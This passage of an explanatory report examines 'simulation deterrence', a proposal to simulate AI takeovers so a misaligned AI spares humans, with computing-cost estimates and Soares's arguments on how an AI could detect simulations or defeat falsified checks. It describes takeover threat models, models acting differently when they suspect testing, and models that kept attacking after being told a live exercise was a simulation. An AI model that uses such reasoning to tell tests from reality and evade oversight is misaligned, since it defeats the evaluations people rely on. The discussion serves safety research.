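# The computing cost and realism of simulating AI takeovers to deter misaligned AI

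## The proposal to simulate AI takeovers

Simulation deterrence is a proposed way of protecting people from an artificial intelligence that they can no longer control. A future civilization with enormous computing resources would simulate many societies like the present one, let an AI seize power in each, and reward the simulated AIs that left their humans alive. An AI that seized power in base reality (the physical world, not a simulation) could not tell whether it was simulated, so it would have a selfish reason to spare the people around it. The idea dates from 2007. One of the oldest objections is that simulating whole worlds convincingly and in large numbers may need more computing power than anyone will ever have.

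The proposal responds to the risk of a takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. A misaligned AI more capable than humans might take control of the world, and might then kill everyone because it had other uses for the planet, even if it did not hate them. If its aim were to settle space quickly, the fastest way to start might be to turn the Earth into a factory for probes, which would make the planet uninhabitable. By then, people would have nothing to offer the AI and no way to stop it.

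Supporters of simulation deterrence argue that the missing leverage could come from a different history, in which people built a superintelligent AI that shared their aims and with its help came to control a large part of the universe. This aligned civilization never meets the AI that took over in base reality, and influences it only through that AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. An AI that kills its humans gains a little if it is in base reality but forfeits a reward if it is in a simulation, so its choice should depend on how likely it thinks each case is and how the gain compares with the reward.

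In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to take such doubt seriously. He argued that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, most minds with experiences like ours are inside one. In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described a human version of the deterrent. His Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him, which will be tortured unless it surrenders, and he cannot know that he is not the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, though Elga was uneasy about this conclusion. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Rolf Nelson guessed that Elga himself would have held out. Nelson granted that people hear such arguments and go on living as before, but he was interested in whether an AI might accept one.

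### Nelson's promise and the coin puzzle

Nelson had proposed the idea earlier that year on SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI. He gave the example of an AI that escapes control in 2040, whose only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places, and which is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware. Nelson suggested making a public promise decades in advance. If 2040 goes well and the first powerful AI is friendly, its makers will later ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. They will run the copy until it believes it is deciding the fate of mankind. If it moves to destroy people, they will shut it down before it finishes C. If it rewrites its own code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, they will let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the internet would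 know of the promise and could not rule out that it was the copy.

Whether a reward inside the simulation is enough depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to finish a calculation, Nelson's simulators could reward the copy without giving it anything outside the simulation, because a calculation finished there is still finished. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might not count simulated ones, and would then have to be rewarded in base reality.

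Nelson turned the argument into a puzzle on his blog in October 2007. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One will succeed, but the other will mistakenly build a computable variant of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes its reward. Nobody can find out which is which until it is too late. The puzzle is to find a better strategy than choosing between them by coin toss, which gives an even chance of disaster.

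Suppose Alice is the competent one. Before the toss, she announces that her friendly AI, if she gets to build it, will build an AIXI and feed it exactly the observations it would have had if Bob had won. This AIXI must leave people reasonable freedom or lose all further reward. Bob makes the same announcement, since no one knows which of them is competent. Whoever wins the toss, an AIXI will exist with the same inputs, so it must behave the same way.

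Nelson assumed that AIXI values a ruthless takeover at 1 and a takeover that leaves people free at 0.999. Let *p* be the probability AIXI assigns to being in the simulation. Ruthlessness earns nothing there, so its expected value is 1 − *p*. Restraint is worth 0.999 in either case, so it is the better choice once *p* exceeds 0.001. A fair coin puts *p* near one half. AIXI also favours hypotheses that take fewer bits to describe, but the deterrent would fail only if this preference counted against the simulation by about ten bits, a factor of roughly a thousand. On these assumptions, the chance of a tolerable outcome rises from a half to nearly one. A single simulation is enough in the puzzle because the coin makes the good history as likely as the bad one.

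Nelson noted that the proposal also works only if AIXI's environment can be simulated. He stipulated that the friendly AI would cut off the reward if it could not compute how the world would respond to AIXI's actions. He left for future work whether a "cardboard box" with the right inputs and outputs could replace a full simulated world.

By December, Nelson (2007) was describing the scheme in *Things that could go wrong* as a possible last line of defence, with a small but not negligible chance of success. In the comments, he passed on an objection from the writer Gwern that the computing power for the simulation might not credibly be available. An AI could run heavier and heavier computations to test whether its universe had a limit, so the simulators would have to deter it from testing or fake the results. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) added to the list of possible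 failures that the simulation might require too many resources, or that nobody in the good future would bother to run it even if it required few. Nelson had always intended the promise to use at most a hundred-thousandth of the future's resources.

### Matolcsi's version

Discussion of the idea continued at the margins of the field. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed a related idea called "anthropic capture", and Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* described "Rolf Nelson's attack", in which a friendly AI tests all possible "Young Rogue AIs". In September 2024 David Matolcsi, a writer on AI safety, published the version that most of the later debate is about. He did not claim that its parts were new. He wrote it up partly so that a future AI might read it as evidence that civilizations like ours make such plans.

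In Matolcsi's proposal, an aligned civilization spreads until it meets advanced aliens or reaches the limit set by cosmic expansion. It then uses a small fraction of its resources to run many simulations of societies about to build AI. Each simulation only has to look real to an AI that is just capable enough to take over the world and has not yet built far larger computers or smarter successors. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be realistic enough. As a fallback, he suggests using real planets under an artificial sky with fake stars, where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots watch.

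When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must stabilize the situation, prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must then modify its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans, and so that the humans can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, with only the interference needed to stop them from wiping themselves out. The simulators inspect the modified AI with the help of their own superintelligent systems instead of waiting out the billion years. If the commitment is sound, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in their own universe, which it can use however it likes except to torture sentient beings.

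The figure of ten planets is a placeholder, and Matolcsi gave a rough schedule for adjusting it. The reward shrinks in proportion to the number of people the AI kills during the takeover. An AI that leaves at least some humans permanently alive and free still gets two planets. It can earn ten more by improving Earth in ways that the simulators approve of and the inhabitants do not really object to. A paperclip-maximizing AI that complies loses one planet if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is in a simulation.

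An AI that starts harming its humans gets no planets. The simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi did not want this to amount to a threat, both for moral reasons and because a clever AI might have a policy of ignoring threats. He wanted every AI in the scheme to be better off for having existed. He suggested different terms for AIs that care only about their own survival. An AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity is certain to survive, one that only spares people has a 50% chance, and one that does neither has at most a 25% chance.

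The AI has to commit itself before it becomes much smarter or better informed, and before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. According to Matolcsi, such attempts include building successors clever enough to see through the deception, settling space on a large scale, and running experiments or computations chosen because they would take a lot of computing power to simulate. An AI that does any of these things before committing itself forfeits the payment, even if it has not hurt anyone. This condition provides a way to deter the probe, which Nelson had not explained how to do in 2007.

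The rule may do more than any other part of the scheme to limit the computing it needs. The simulators have to cover only one planet, and they can end a run as soon as the AI has either bound itself or broken the terms. Without the rule, an AI could put off its decision until it had planet-sized computers and probes in other solar systems, and the simulators would have to give it a convincing universe to explore. An AI in base reality is free to expand after binding itself, and will grow surer that it isn't in a simulation, since no one would simulate so large a world. The humans are safe by then because the commitment is already in the AI's code. It is less clear how long the AI would take to bind itself. Making a reliable and permanent change to one's own goals is close to solving the alignment problem, and Matolcsi allowed the AI as much time as it needs, all of which the simulators would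 have to simulate.

### From suspicion to cost

Nobody can test the proposal on an AI that has taken over the world, but developers do test their current models, and those models often notice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cited Anthropic's own finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. That figure doesn't show how the choices changed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured a change directly by giving a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the previous version, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was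 quick and used one artificial environment.

Other results suggest that suspecting a test is not enough. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that telling a model about the evaluation made no significant difference to its behaviour, while telling it the evaluation's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed its behaviour considerably. In September 2026 Anthropic described cases in which Claude models had been told that a security exercise was a simulation but were connected to the real internet. The models tended to discount the evidence of this and continue attacking. Models can evidently use the belief that they are in a simulation as an excuse for recklessness. An AI also needs some idea of what the people outside the simulation want, which is why Matolcsi stated his terms publicly.

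Teaching an AI the belief directly would take less computing, because no one would have to build a simulation. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) sets out a "Simulation Theology", a worldview in which the simulation exists for humanity's sake and an AI that harms people risks ending it. But the deterrent is only as strong as the AI's belief. In Matolcsi's scheme, the AI is supposed to infer that it is probably in a simulation from the fact that successful civilizations would run a great many of them. An AI that could calculate the computing required would know if those civilizations didn't have enough.

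*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* applies the same reasoning on a small scale. If a user claims to control a country's nuclear arsenal and asks an AI whether to use it to make the AI ruler of the world, the AI can work out that someone could stage the question in about a minute, and should assume it is a test. Staging a world with billions of people in it would take far more resources.

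The amount of computing the proposal requires matters only if the AI cares about the offer and the simulators keep their word. Both conditions are open to dispute, but the rest of this report assumes they hold. The required computing then has four parts.

The first thing to simulate is the AI's own mind. Simulators cannot replace the AI with an actor, because they want to observe its decision. Matolcsi noted that they also cannot exclude AIs that might be conscious, because a conscious AI in base reality would then know it was not in a simulation. The computation required is usually measured in operations, which are elementary steps of computation, and given as either a total or a rate per second. The size of the mind depends heavily on when the simulation stops. A mature AI, meaning the same AI after it has expanded to run on the energy of a star or more, would take vastly more computation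 to simulate than a young one.

The cost of simulating the AI's surroundings, including the people, depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation matches what an observer inside would see and measure in base reality. The highest-fidelity simulation would compute every atom of a planet, while one near the low end would compute only what the AI looks at. Matolcsi would prefer to use simulated humans with no inner experience, or willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI could detect these, he would simulate conscious people and owe them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed, which would add to the cost.

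The total resources needed also depend on the number of simulations and the payments to AIs that comply. Suppose the civilization runs *N* simulations, each using *M* for the mind and *S* for the surroundings, and gives *G* to each AI that complies. If a fraction *f* of the AIs comply, the total is *N* × (*M* + *S* + *fG*), with everything in a common unit. An effective deterrent pushes *f* towards one, which increases total payments. How big *N* and *G* have to be depends on how likely the AI thinks it is that any civilization succeeded at alignment.

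There are roughly three views on whether these simulations are feasible or necessary. Matolcsi holds that simulations good enough to fool a young AI would take only a tiny share of the resources in the reachable universe, the galaxies a civilization could still get to before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. A small minority of the civilization's citizens could therefore supply what the simulations need. In *Distinguishing test from training*, Nate Soares argues against present-day developers who hope to keep an AI unsure whether it has left training. He says reality is far larger and richer in computing power than any simulation they could build, and a capable AI would find ways to check. Several critics of Matolcsi, including Soares, think the simulations are unnecessary because an aligned civilization could predict what misaligned AIs would do and reward good behaviour based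 on that prediction.

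## The case that a future civilization could afford it

Optimists argue that a civilization controlling many galaxies could devote enormous computing power to simulations while using only a tiny share of its resources, and that a simulated world may need far less computing than one might expect from its size.

In November 2007, on the blog that carries *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson drafted an "Open Promise" that left its content blank. After the Singularity, the arrival of AI far more capable than humans, the people who had made it would ask an AI which promise they would have done best to make beforehand, and then keep that one. A promise would qualify only if keeping it took no more than about 0.00001 of their resources and required nobody to do anything they found blatantly unethical. Having made it would also have to improve humanity's prospects by a factor of at least 0.00001, for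 example by cutting the chance of destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. Nelson offered simulation deterrence as a reason to think that at least one promise would qualify. If none did, the people who had made the Open Promise would not have to do anything.

This puts a ceiling on what the simulators would spend, but it doesn't show that the simulations would fit under the ceiling.

Matolcsi's proposal does not need the whole civilization to agree to any such budget, because he expects a small minority to provide the resources, and he has said that he would contribute a lot of his own. In the discussion under his proposal, he supposed that everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe. Eighty people would then own a hundred-millionth of it, which he thought was roughly enough to compensate an AI for a year's delay in settling space. By the same division, Nelson's ceiling equals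 the shares of 80,000 people. Matolcsi also expected the simulations to take few resources compared with compensating the AIs. People usually support that expectation with a calculation that Bostrom made for a different purpose.

### Bostrom's estimate

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many operations it would take to run every human mind that has ever existed, starting with a single brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, which computers could already replicate, to get about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. A second method, which multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire, gives 10^16 to 10^17. Sensory input adds almost nothing to these figures, since the senses deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second.

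Bostrom then multiplied:

100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

He gave the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which is too low by a factor of about fifteen. The first three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, so the range should be 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37.

Bostrom took his hardware figure from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, who estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second. This computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in at most a millionth of a second on Bostrom's printed figures, or up to 15 millionths on the corrected ones. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because he had said that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter.

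A takeover history would usually involve fewer lives than this. Eight billion people living for 50 years add up to about a twelfth of all the human life that Bostrom counted. Even if each simulation covered all of human history and the highest estimate of the brain's computing power were right, one planetary computer could run about 67,000 simulations every second. If all the AIs in them complied, the simulators would owe 670,000 planets for one second of computing. If Bostrom's figures are even roughly right, Matolcsi is correct that the payments would require far more resources than the computing.

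Later work on the brain has not much changed this. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways to estimate the answer and consulted more than 30 experts. One was to add up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second would cover learning and the ordinary signalling between neurons, and he argued that the brain's other kinds of signalling would not add much. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the report, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

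The table multiplies several estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain by Bostrom's 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life. The last row is an arbitrary pessimistic case in which a brain needs ten thousand times as much computing power as Bostrom's highest estimate.

| Basis for the brain estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Operations for all human history | Time on a planetary computer |
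|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina | 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 15 billionths of a second |
| Carlsmith's judgement | 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 150 billionths of a second |
| Synapses and firing rates, upper end | 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 millionths of a second |
| Pessimistic case | 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^41 | 0.15 seconds |

Carlsmith's question is also closer than Bostrom's to what simulation deterrence requires. Bostrom was counting minds with experiences like ours, so he had to assume that a computer running a detailed enough copy of a brain would be conscious, which he acknowledged some people dispute. To convince an AI, simulated people only need to behave like real ones. There is also no doubt that a computer could run the simulated AI, since it is already a computer program.

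### What physics allows

The figure for the planetary computer is the least certain in the calculation, since it is a rough estimate for a machine that nobody has designed in detail. One way to check it is to look at the energy that computing requires. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), an article on the space exploration website Centauri Dreams, puts the resulting limit at 3.5 × 10^13 bit operations per erg (3.5 × 10^20 per joule) at 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm day on Earth.

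At this efficiency, 10^42 bit operations per second would take about 3 × 10^21 watts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sun's output. A civilization with many stars could easily supply that. Getting rid of the heat is harder. A ball the size of the Earth at 300 kelvin radiates only about 2 × 10^17 watts, about 12,000 times too little. The builders would have to spread the planet's mass into a thin structure with a very large surface, or compute in a way that erases few bits. A solid ball could still perform about 8 × 10^37 bit operations per second, enough to run Bostrom's simulation of all human history in a fifth of a second, even at the highest estimate of the brain's computing power.

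If one simulation took 1.5 × 10^37 bit operations, it would use about 4 × 10^16 joules at the same efficiency, roughly what the world now uses in half an hour. This figure is too low, because a single floating-point operation involves many bit operations. Allowing a thousand for each raises the total to about 25 days of the world's energy use, which the sun gives off in about a ten-millionth of a second. Real machines would fall short of Landauer's limit, perhaps by a long way, but even one star provides far more energy than these figures require.

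The absolute upper bound is much higher. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that a one-kilogram computer could do. In quantum mechanics, a physical system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy it has, the shorter that time is. A computer with average energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. By *E* = *mc*², one kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, on some 10^31 bits.

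Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine. To use all its energy, it would have to convert all its matter to energy, so its memory would be a plasma at roughly a billion kelvin, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Its operators would need complete control over that plasma and would have to correct its errors, and each correction expels heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the one-litre machine would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the sun's output.

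Lloyd also considered ordinary matter that stays intact. If every atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, and each bit changed about 10^15 times a second, the kilogram would perform about 10^40 operations per second. At the highest brain estimate, that is enough to simulate more than 600 complete human histories every second. Lloyd thought storage at this density was physically possible, but he noted that getting data in and out would be a serious problem. Reading and rewriting even 10^23 bits one at a time, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

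*Simulation Inferences*, an essay on Gwern's website, compares Bostrom's estimate with Lloyd's limit. To be cautious, it raises the number of operations needed to simulate a civilization by a factor of 100,000, to between 10^38 and 10^41. Lloyd's one-kilogram machine could still run billions of such simulations every second. Because the exact limit is unlikely to be reached, the essay also calculates how fast ordinary processors filling a volume equal to the Earth's would have to be to match Lloyd's machine. Each litre would have to perform about 5 × 10^26 operations per second. For comparison, Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, or about 10^24 per litre. But Drexler's figure leaves out the power supply and cooling, which would limit a machine as large as a planet.

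Bostrom's argument does not require computers near Lloyd's bound. He used the planetary computer because it assumed only mechanisms that engineers already understood, and he treated it as a lower bound on what an advanced civilization could build. An Earth's mass of Lloyd's ordinary-matter computers would be more than 10^22 times as fast as the planetary computer. The optimists' case therefore requires no breakthrough in physics, but it does require engineering at a scale that nobody has attempted.

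### What the estimate leaves out

Bostrom's total covers only brains. He left out the land, the weather, scientific instruments, computers and any AI because he thought that brains would require most of the computation.

Bostrom argued that a simulation needs only enough detail that the people in it, behaving in normal human ways, would notice nothing wrong. He agreed that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible unless someone discovers radically new physics. Simulators could ignore the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, reduce distant stars to the few properties that people can observe, and fill in other microscopic detail only when someone was about to look. A person using an electron microscope has to see something plausible, but usually can't check it against unobserved parts of the microscopic world. The simulators would know when to add detail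 because they could track what every simulated person believed. If they made a mistake, they could edit the memories of whoever had noticed, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

Bostrom recognized computers as an exception, because people can check their results, which depend on microscopic events that nobody watches. Simulators might therefore have to represent every computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements. In 2003 he could disregard this requirement, since the computing power of all the world's computers was negligible compared with that of a planetary computer. He added in a footnote that as people built more and faster computers, simulating them might come to require more computation than simulating brains.

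That footnote matters more for simulating a takeover than for simulating the human past, because a society that can build an AI capable of seizing power will have many fast computers. Suppose the AI performs 10^24 operations per second, as many as a billion brains on Carlsmith's figure. Over ten years it would perform about 3 × 10^32 operations. Eight billion human brains would perform about 2.4 × 10^33 in the same time, so they would still account for more of the computation than the AI. If reproducing an operation takes about as much computation as performing it, the planetary computer could reproduce the AI's ten years of operations in less than a billionth of a second.

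Bostrom's argument that simulating the surroundings would take little computing applies less easily to an AI, because it relies on the limits of human observers. An AI might compare far more measurements than any person could and remember all of them. Editing its memory is also more delicate, since the simulators want to see what it decides on its own. They could erase its discovery of a flaw without changing its goals, but they would have to be sure the edit did not affect the decision. Matolcsi thinks simulators could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thinking, though he is unsure whether interfering with its thinking would be ethical.

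### One planet against many stars

Optimists reply that the AI would be badly outmatched. A young AI has the computers of one planet and perhaps a few years to use them, while the simulators have many star systems, superintelligent systems of their own, and as long as they like to prepare. In the example above, a single planetary computer is 10^18 times as fast as all the AI's hardware together. Even if simulating convincing surroundings took a million times as much computation as simulating the brains and the AI combined, that computer could do it in a few thousandths of a second.

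If the AI runs an experiment that is hard to fake, the simulators can also pause the simulated world while they work out what the AI should see, and nobody inside will notice. The AI can still increase the amount of computation needed by demanding a lot of detail at once, but it cannot overwhelm the simulators by demanding that detail quickly.

The AI also cannot directly find out how much computing power exists outside its own world. Matolcsi finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that no universe-spanning civilization was simulating it, since it cannot know what kinds of computation are possible outside or whether the same physics applies there. He suggests giving some simulated worlds a much smaller universe than the real one. An AI that had read this suggestion could not infer the simulators' computing power from the size of the universe it sees.

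These advantages shrink as the AI gains computing power. An AI that has converted its own planets into computers is no longer 10^18 times slower than a planetary computer, so Matolcsi requires the AI to commit itself early, before it reaches that stage.

The AI is supposed to expect a reward because the simulators probably descend from a society much like the one around it, and so would want people spared. Appealing to unknown physics weakens this argument, because the stranger the outside world might be, the less reason the AI has to think that anyone there cares about humans. *Simulation Inferences* avoids this problem by assuming that the simulators' universe has laws similar to ours. The optimists can make the same assumption, since Bostrom's estimate already fits within known physics.

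## The case that an AI would see through the simulation

A simulation can be unconvincing even with plenty of computing power. In 2022, Soares argued against trying to keep an AI unsure whether its training has ended, because reality has features that developers could not feasibly copy. The developers hoped that an AI that suspected it was still in training would not risk betraying its operators, since training penalizes betrayal.

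Soares asked his readers to imagine that slow and rather stupid aliens were running a copy of their mind through a series of nested simulations, and to consider how the copy would know when it had reached the real world. He suggested that an AI in that position could measure how much computing power its world contained. With less effort, it could also consider where it came from, how the world had reacted to it, and how simple the laws of nature were.

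Matolcsi's rule against testing gives the simulators little protection here, because an AI can hardly avoid noticing what its world is like.

### What only reality contains

An AI in a world like the video game Minecraft would find a landscape of large blocks and perhaps a few signs in English. Nothing there could explain who invented English or what machine the AI was running on, so the AI would have good reason to suspect a larger world outside. Soares thinks reality is the first place big enough to explain both the AI and the people who made it. In reality, the AI could trace its thoughts to chips in a data centre, the chips to factories, and the factories to a species with ancestors in the fossil record.

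A developer with a few data centres cannot simulate all that. It is easier for the aligned civilization, because it is simulating a society that builds an AI, and that simulation already includes the factories and fossils. The simulators would have to write whatever history they did not compute, and make it consistent enough to withstand study by an AI cleverer than a human historian. They would also have to keep the AI's mind consistent with the simulated chips that supposedly run it, in case the AI examined them. On one of Matolcsi's real planets under an artificial sky, the AI would be right about its own origins and mistaken only about the stars.

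Soares used the stock market as an example of how the world reacts. Suppose an AI makes a series of superhumanly clever trades. Within a day, people notice the strange prices and respond with a billion trades, each reflecting someone's attempt to work out what is going on. Soares thought simulators could easily invent a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that show human intelligence responding to something smarter. He acknowledged elsewhere that the stock market might be the wrong example, but was confident that a suitable one exists.

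This is also much less of a problem for superintelligent simulators. On Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for a brain, a billion people thinking for ten minutes each would take 6 × 10^26 operations. The planetary computer could perform these in less than a millionth of a billionth of a second. The AI would then see real reactions from a billion intelligent programs, and those reactions would not reveal what the programs were running on.

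The example does count against saving computation by filling the simulation with crude puppets. They might be convincing in a conversation, but probably not in a market, where prices depend on what millions of people think of each other's plans. Matolcsi prefers simulated people without inner experience, but they would still have to be intelligent.

### The argument from simplicity

Soares's point about the laws of nature depends less on the simulators' abilities, so it weakens less when they become superintelligent. It relies on AIXI's preference for hypotheses that take fewer bits to describe. Soares guessed that the source code of Minecraft is considerably more complicated than the laws of physics. The shortest explanation of a Minecraft world might therefore be a universe with simple laws in which, after billions of years, somebody writes Minecraft. An AI that observes physics like ours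 has no such reason to infer an outer world, because the laws it sees are already simple and adding a world with a computer in it makes the explanation longer.

The number of extra bits matters a great deal, because each one halves the weight that the AI gives to being in a simulation. If complying would lose the AI one planet in base reality but gain it ten in a simulation, the AI does better by complying as long as it puts the probability of a simulation above one in eleven. An AI that would otherwise expect a thousand simulated worlds like its own for every real one would still comply after a penalty of 13 bits, but not after 14.

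The actual penalty may be small. If the simulators' universe has the same laws as the AI's, the simulation hypothesis requires no second set of laws. It has to specify where in that universe the AI is, but so does the hypothesis that the AI is on a real planet, since a universe contains many planets.

Matolcsi replies that the AI cannot know what physics or computers exist outside its world. This works well against an AI that concludes its surroundings are too big for anyone to simulate, but badly against one that counts the bits needed to describe each hypothesis, because every unfamiliar physical law it has to imagine outside adds bits and makes the simulation less likely.

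Matolcsi has another answer that doesn't require computer simulation. He admitted that simply counting simulated and real worlds may be invalid if the universe is infinite, and that people then talk of a situation's "measure", meaning how much weight it deserves. If simulated worlds turned out to have too little measure, the aligned civilization could instead use its real planets with artificial skies. These would be made of ordinary matter under ordinary physical laws, and Matolcsi found it hard to imagine why they should have less measure than the Earth.

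Soares would go further and reject the question of whether we are in a simulation. If our world exists in many places, some of them simulated, he thinks we should ask to what degree we are in a simulation, and he expects the degree to be low. An AI might then choose whatever was best across all the copies of the world and not care that a few were simulated. Soares conceded that this might be confused metaphysics. Matolcsi guessed that the degree is quite high and asked why Soares thought otherwise.

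An AI that gives little weight to being in a simulation might still be deterred, but the reward would have to be larger. At a weight of only 1%, it would comply for more than 99 planets if it expected the simulators to deliver them. Soares saw no particular reason to expect that, since simulators might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replied that Earth's descendants are the obvious candidates to simulate this moment in its history, and that those who had kept control of their AI would have at least as much reason to do so as a misaligned AI would.

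### A mind that has never seen reality

In a 2010 discussion of Nelson's scheme on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a greatly improved AI might detect small discrepancies in a simulated world. An AI might also work out that detailed simulations would take implausibly large resources in its universe, and should then think it unlikely that it was in one. Another commenter replied that a simulation does not have to be as detailed as reality, because the minds inside it have no reliable experience of reality and so do not know how much detail to expect. For example, if a simulation left out everything below a certain size, an AI that had grown up there might take that limit for a law of nature.

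The reply answers any check that requires the AI to compare its world with the real one, but it does not cover contradictions within the simulated world. If two ways of measuring the same quantity kept giving different results, an AI could tell that something was wrong without having seen the real world. Soares's question about origins is also a check for internal consistency, because it concerns whether the things in the world could have arisen there.

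The deterrent also has to work on an AI in base reality, which will find no flaws in its world but cannot be sure that world is real. Its estimate should depend on how many simulations would look equally flawless. Suppose there are a thousand simulations for every real takeover, and a check would expose 99% of them. Ten flawless simulations remain for each real takeover, so an AI whose world passes the check should still think it is about 91% likely to be in a simulation. But if all thousand share a flaw that the check reveals, an AI whose world passes can conclude that it is in base reality. Simulators could therefore tolerate occasional mistakes far better than a shortcut that exposed every simulation.

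One such shared feature would be the simulators' morality. Matolcsi wants every being in the scheme to end up glad that it existed. He recognizes that a permanently miserable AI might arise in base reality and still not want to be shut down, because it wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. This AI could reason that decent simulators would never have allowed it to exist, conclude that it was in base reality, and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks this case is unlikely, and he would rather accept the gap in the deterrent than create such lives. An AI could not exploit the gap by building a miserable being as an experiment, because his terms forbid this and other tests.

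If simulators used only people without inner experience, any conscious person could infer that they were not in that kind of simulation. As Matolcsi pointed out, the AI cannot use this evidence, because it cannot tell from the outside whether the people around it are conscious.

### Falsifying the AI's checks

Simulators who could not make their world convincing might try to alter the AI's mind instead. In the 2010 discussion, the commenter who defended simplified worlds suggested a general rule: whenever a mind realized it was in a simulation, that thought would be deleted from its working memory. The objector answered that this would require very detailed rules for interfering with minds, and asked what would happen when the AI redesigned its own memory.

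Soares granted that simulators could in principle catch every check the AI made and give it a memory of the check succeeding. But they would have to do this for every clue, including ones that looked innocent until the AI combined them with something else it knew. In a Minecraft world, they would have to notice when the AI began to wonder where the English signs came from and supply a false explanation that fitted its other beliefs. The task would get harder as the AI became more capable and found new ways to discover the truth.

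The AI would also be working against its makers. The plan Soares criticized requires the AI to know that they interfere with its mind, since otherwise it would have no reason to doubt its senses when it reached reality. That knowledge gives it strong reason to protect its thoughts from interference. Soares concluded that anyone who understood a mind well enough to falsify all its checks would also know how to build an aligned AI, and so would have no need for deception.

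This argument is strong when applied to present-day developers, who would turn to deception only because they did not know how to align an AI. The simulators in Matolcsi's scheme have already solved alignment and built an aligned AI, so the objection that they could have built one instead does not apply to them.

But the argument does not show that the simulators can deceive the AIs they simulate. Soares claimed that mastery of a mind would be enough to align it. The simulators need the converse, that being able to align an AI implies mastery of minds, and this may be false. A civilization might learn to build one kind of trustworthy AI without being able to read every strange mind that a careless society could produce. With superintelligent help and unlimited time, it could probably learn to read them, but that is a further assumption.

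Matolcsi's simulators can also tolerate mistakes that Soares's developers cannot. In Soares's scenario, the AI that sees through the deception is about to be released on the real Earth, so a single clue the developers overlook is fatal. When an AI in one of Matolcsi's simulations notices a flaw, the simulators lose that run, but they can correct the flaw and start again without putting anyone in base reality at risk.

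The possibility of tampering might influence even an AI in base reality, whose mind nobody is altering. If the AI cannot set any limit on what superintelligent simulators could hide, it cannot fully trust a test that indicates its world is real. Matolcsi proposed using this doubt by having simulators interfere with an AI's reasoning so that it always underestimated humanity's chance of solving alignment. An AI in base reality that arrived at a very low estimate would then have to consider whether simulators had tampered with its reasoning.

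Doubt about a few measurements helps the deterrent, but the AI must still trust its reasoning enough to conclude that it may be in a simulation. If it could not trust any estimate of humanity's chances, it would have no grounds for a high estimate, and so no reason to expect simulators.

### How well current models recognize tests

The only empirical evidence on this comes from tests of present-day models. Their developers are in the position Soares had in mind, because they have limited resources and the model they are testing may be looking for signs of a test.

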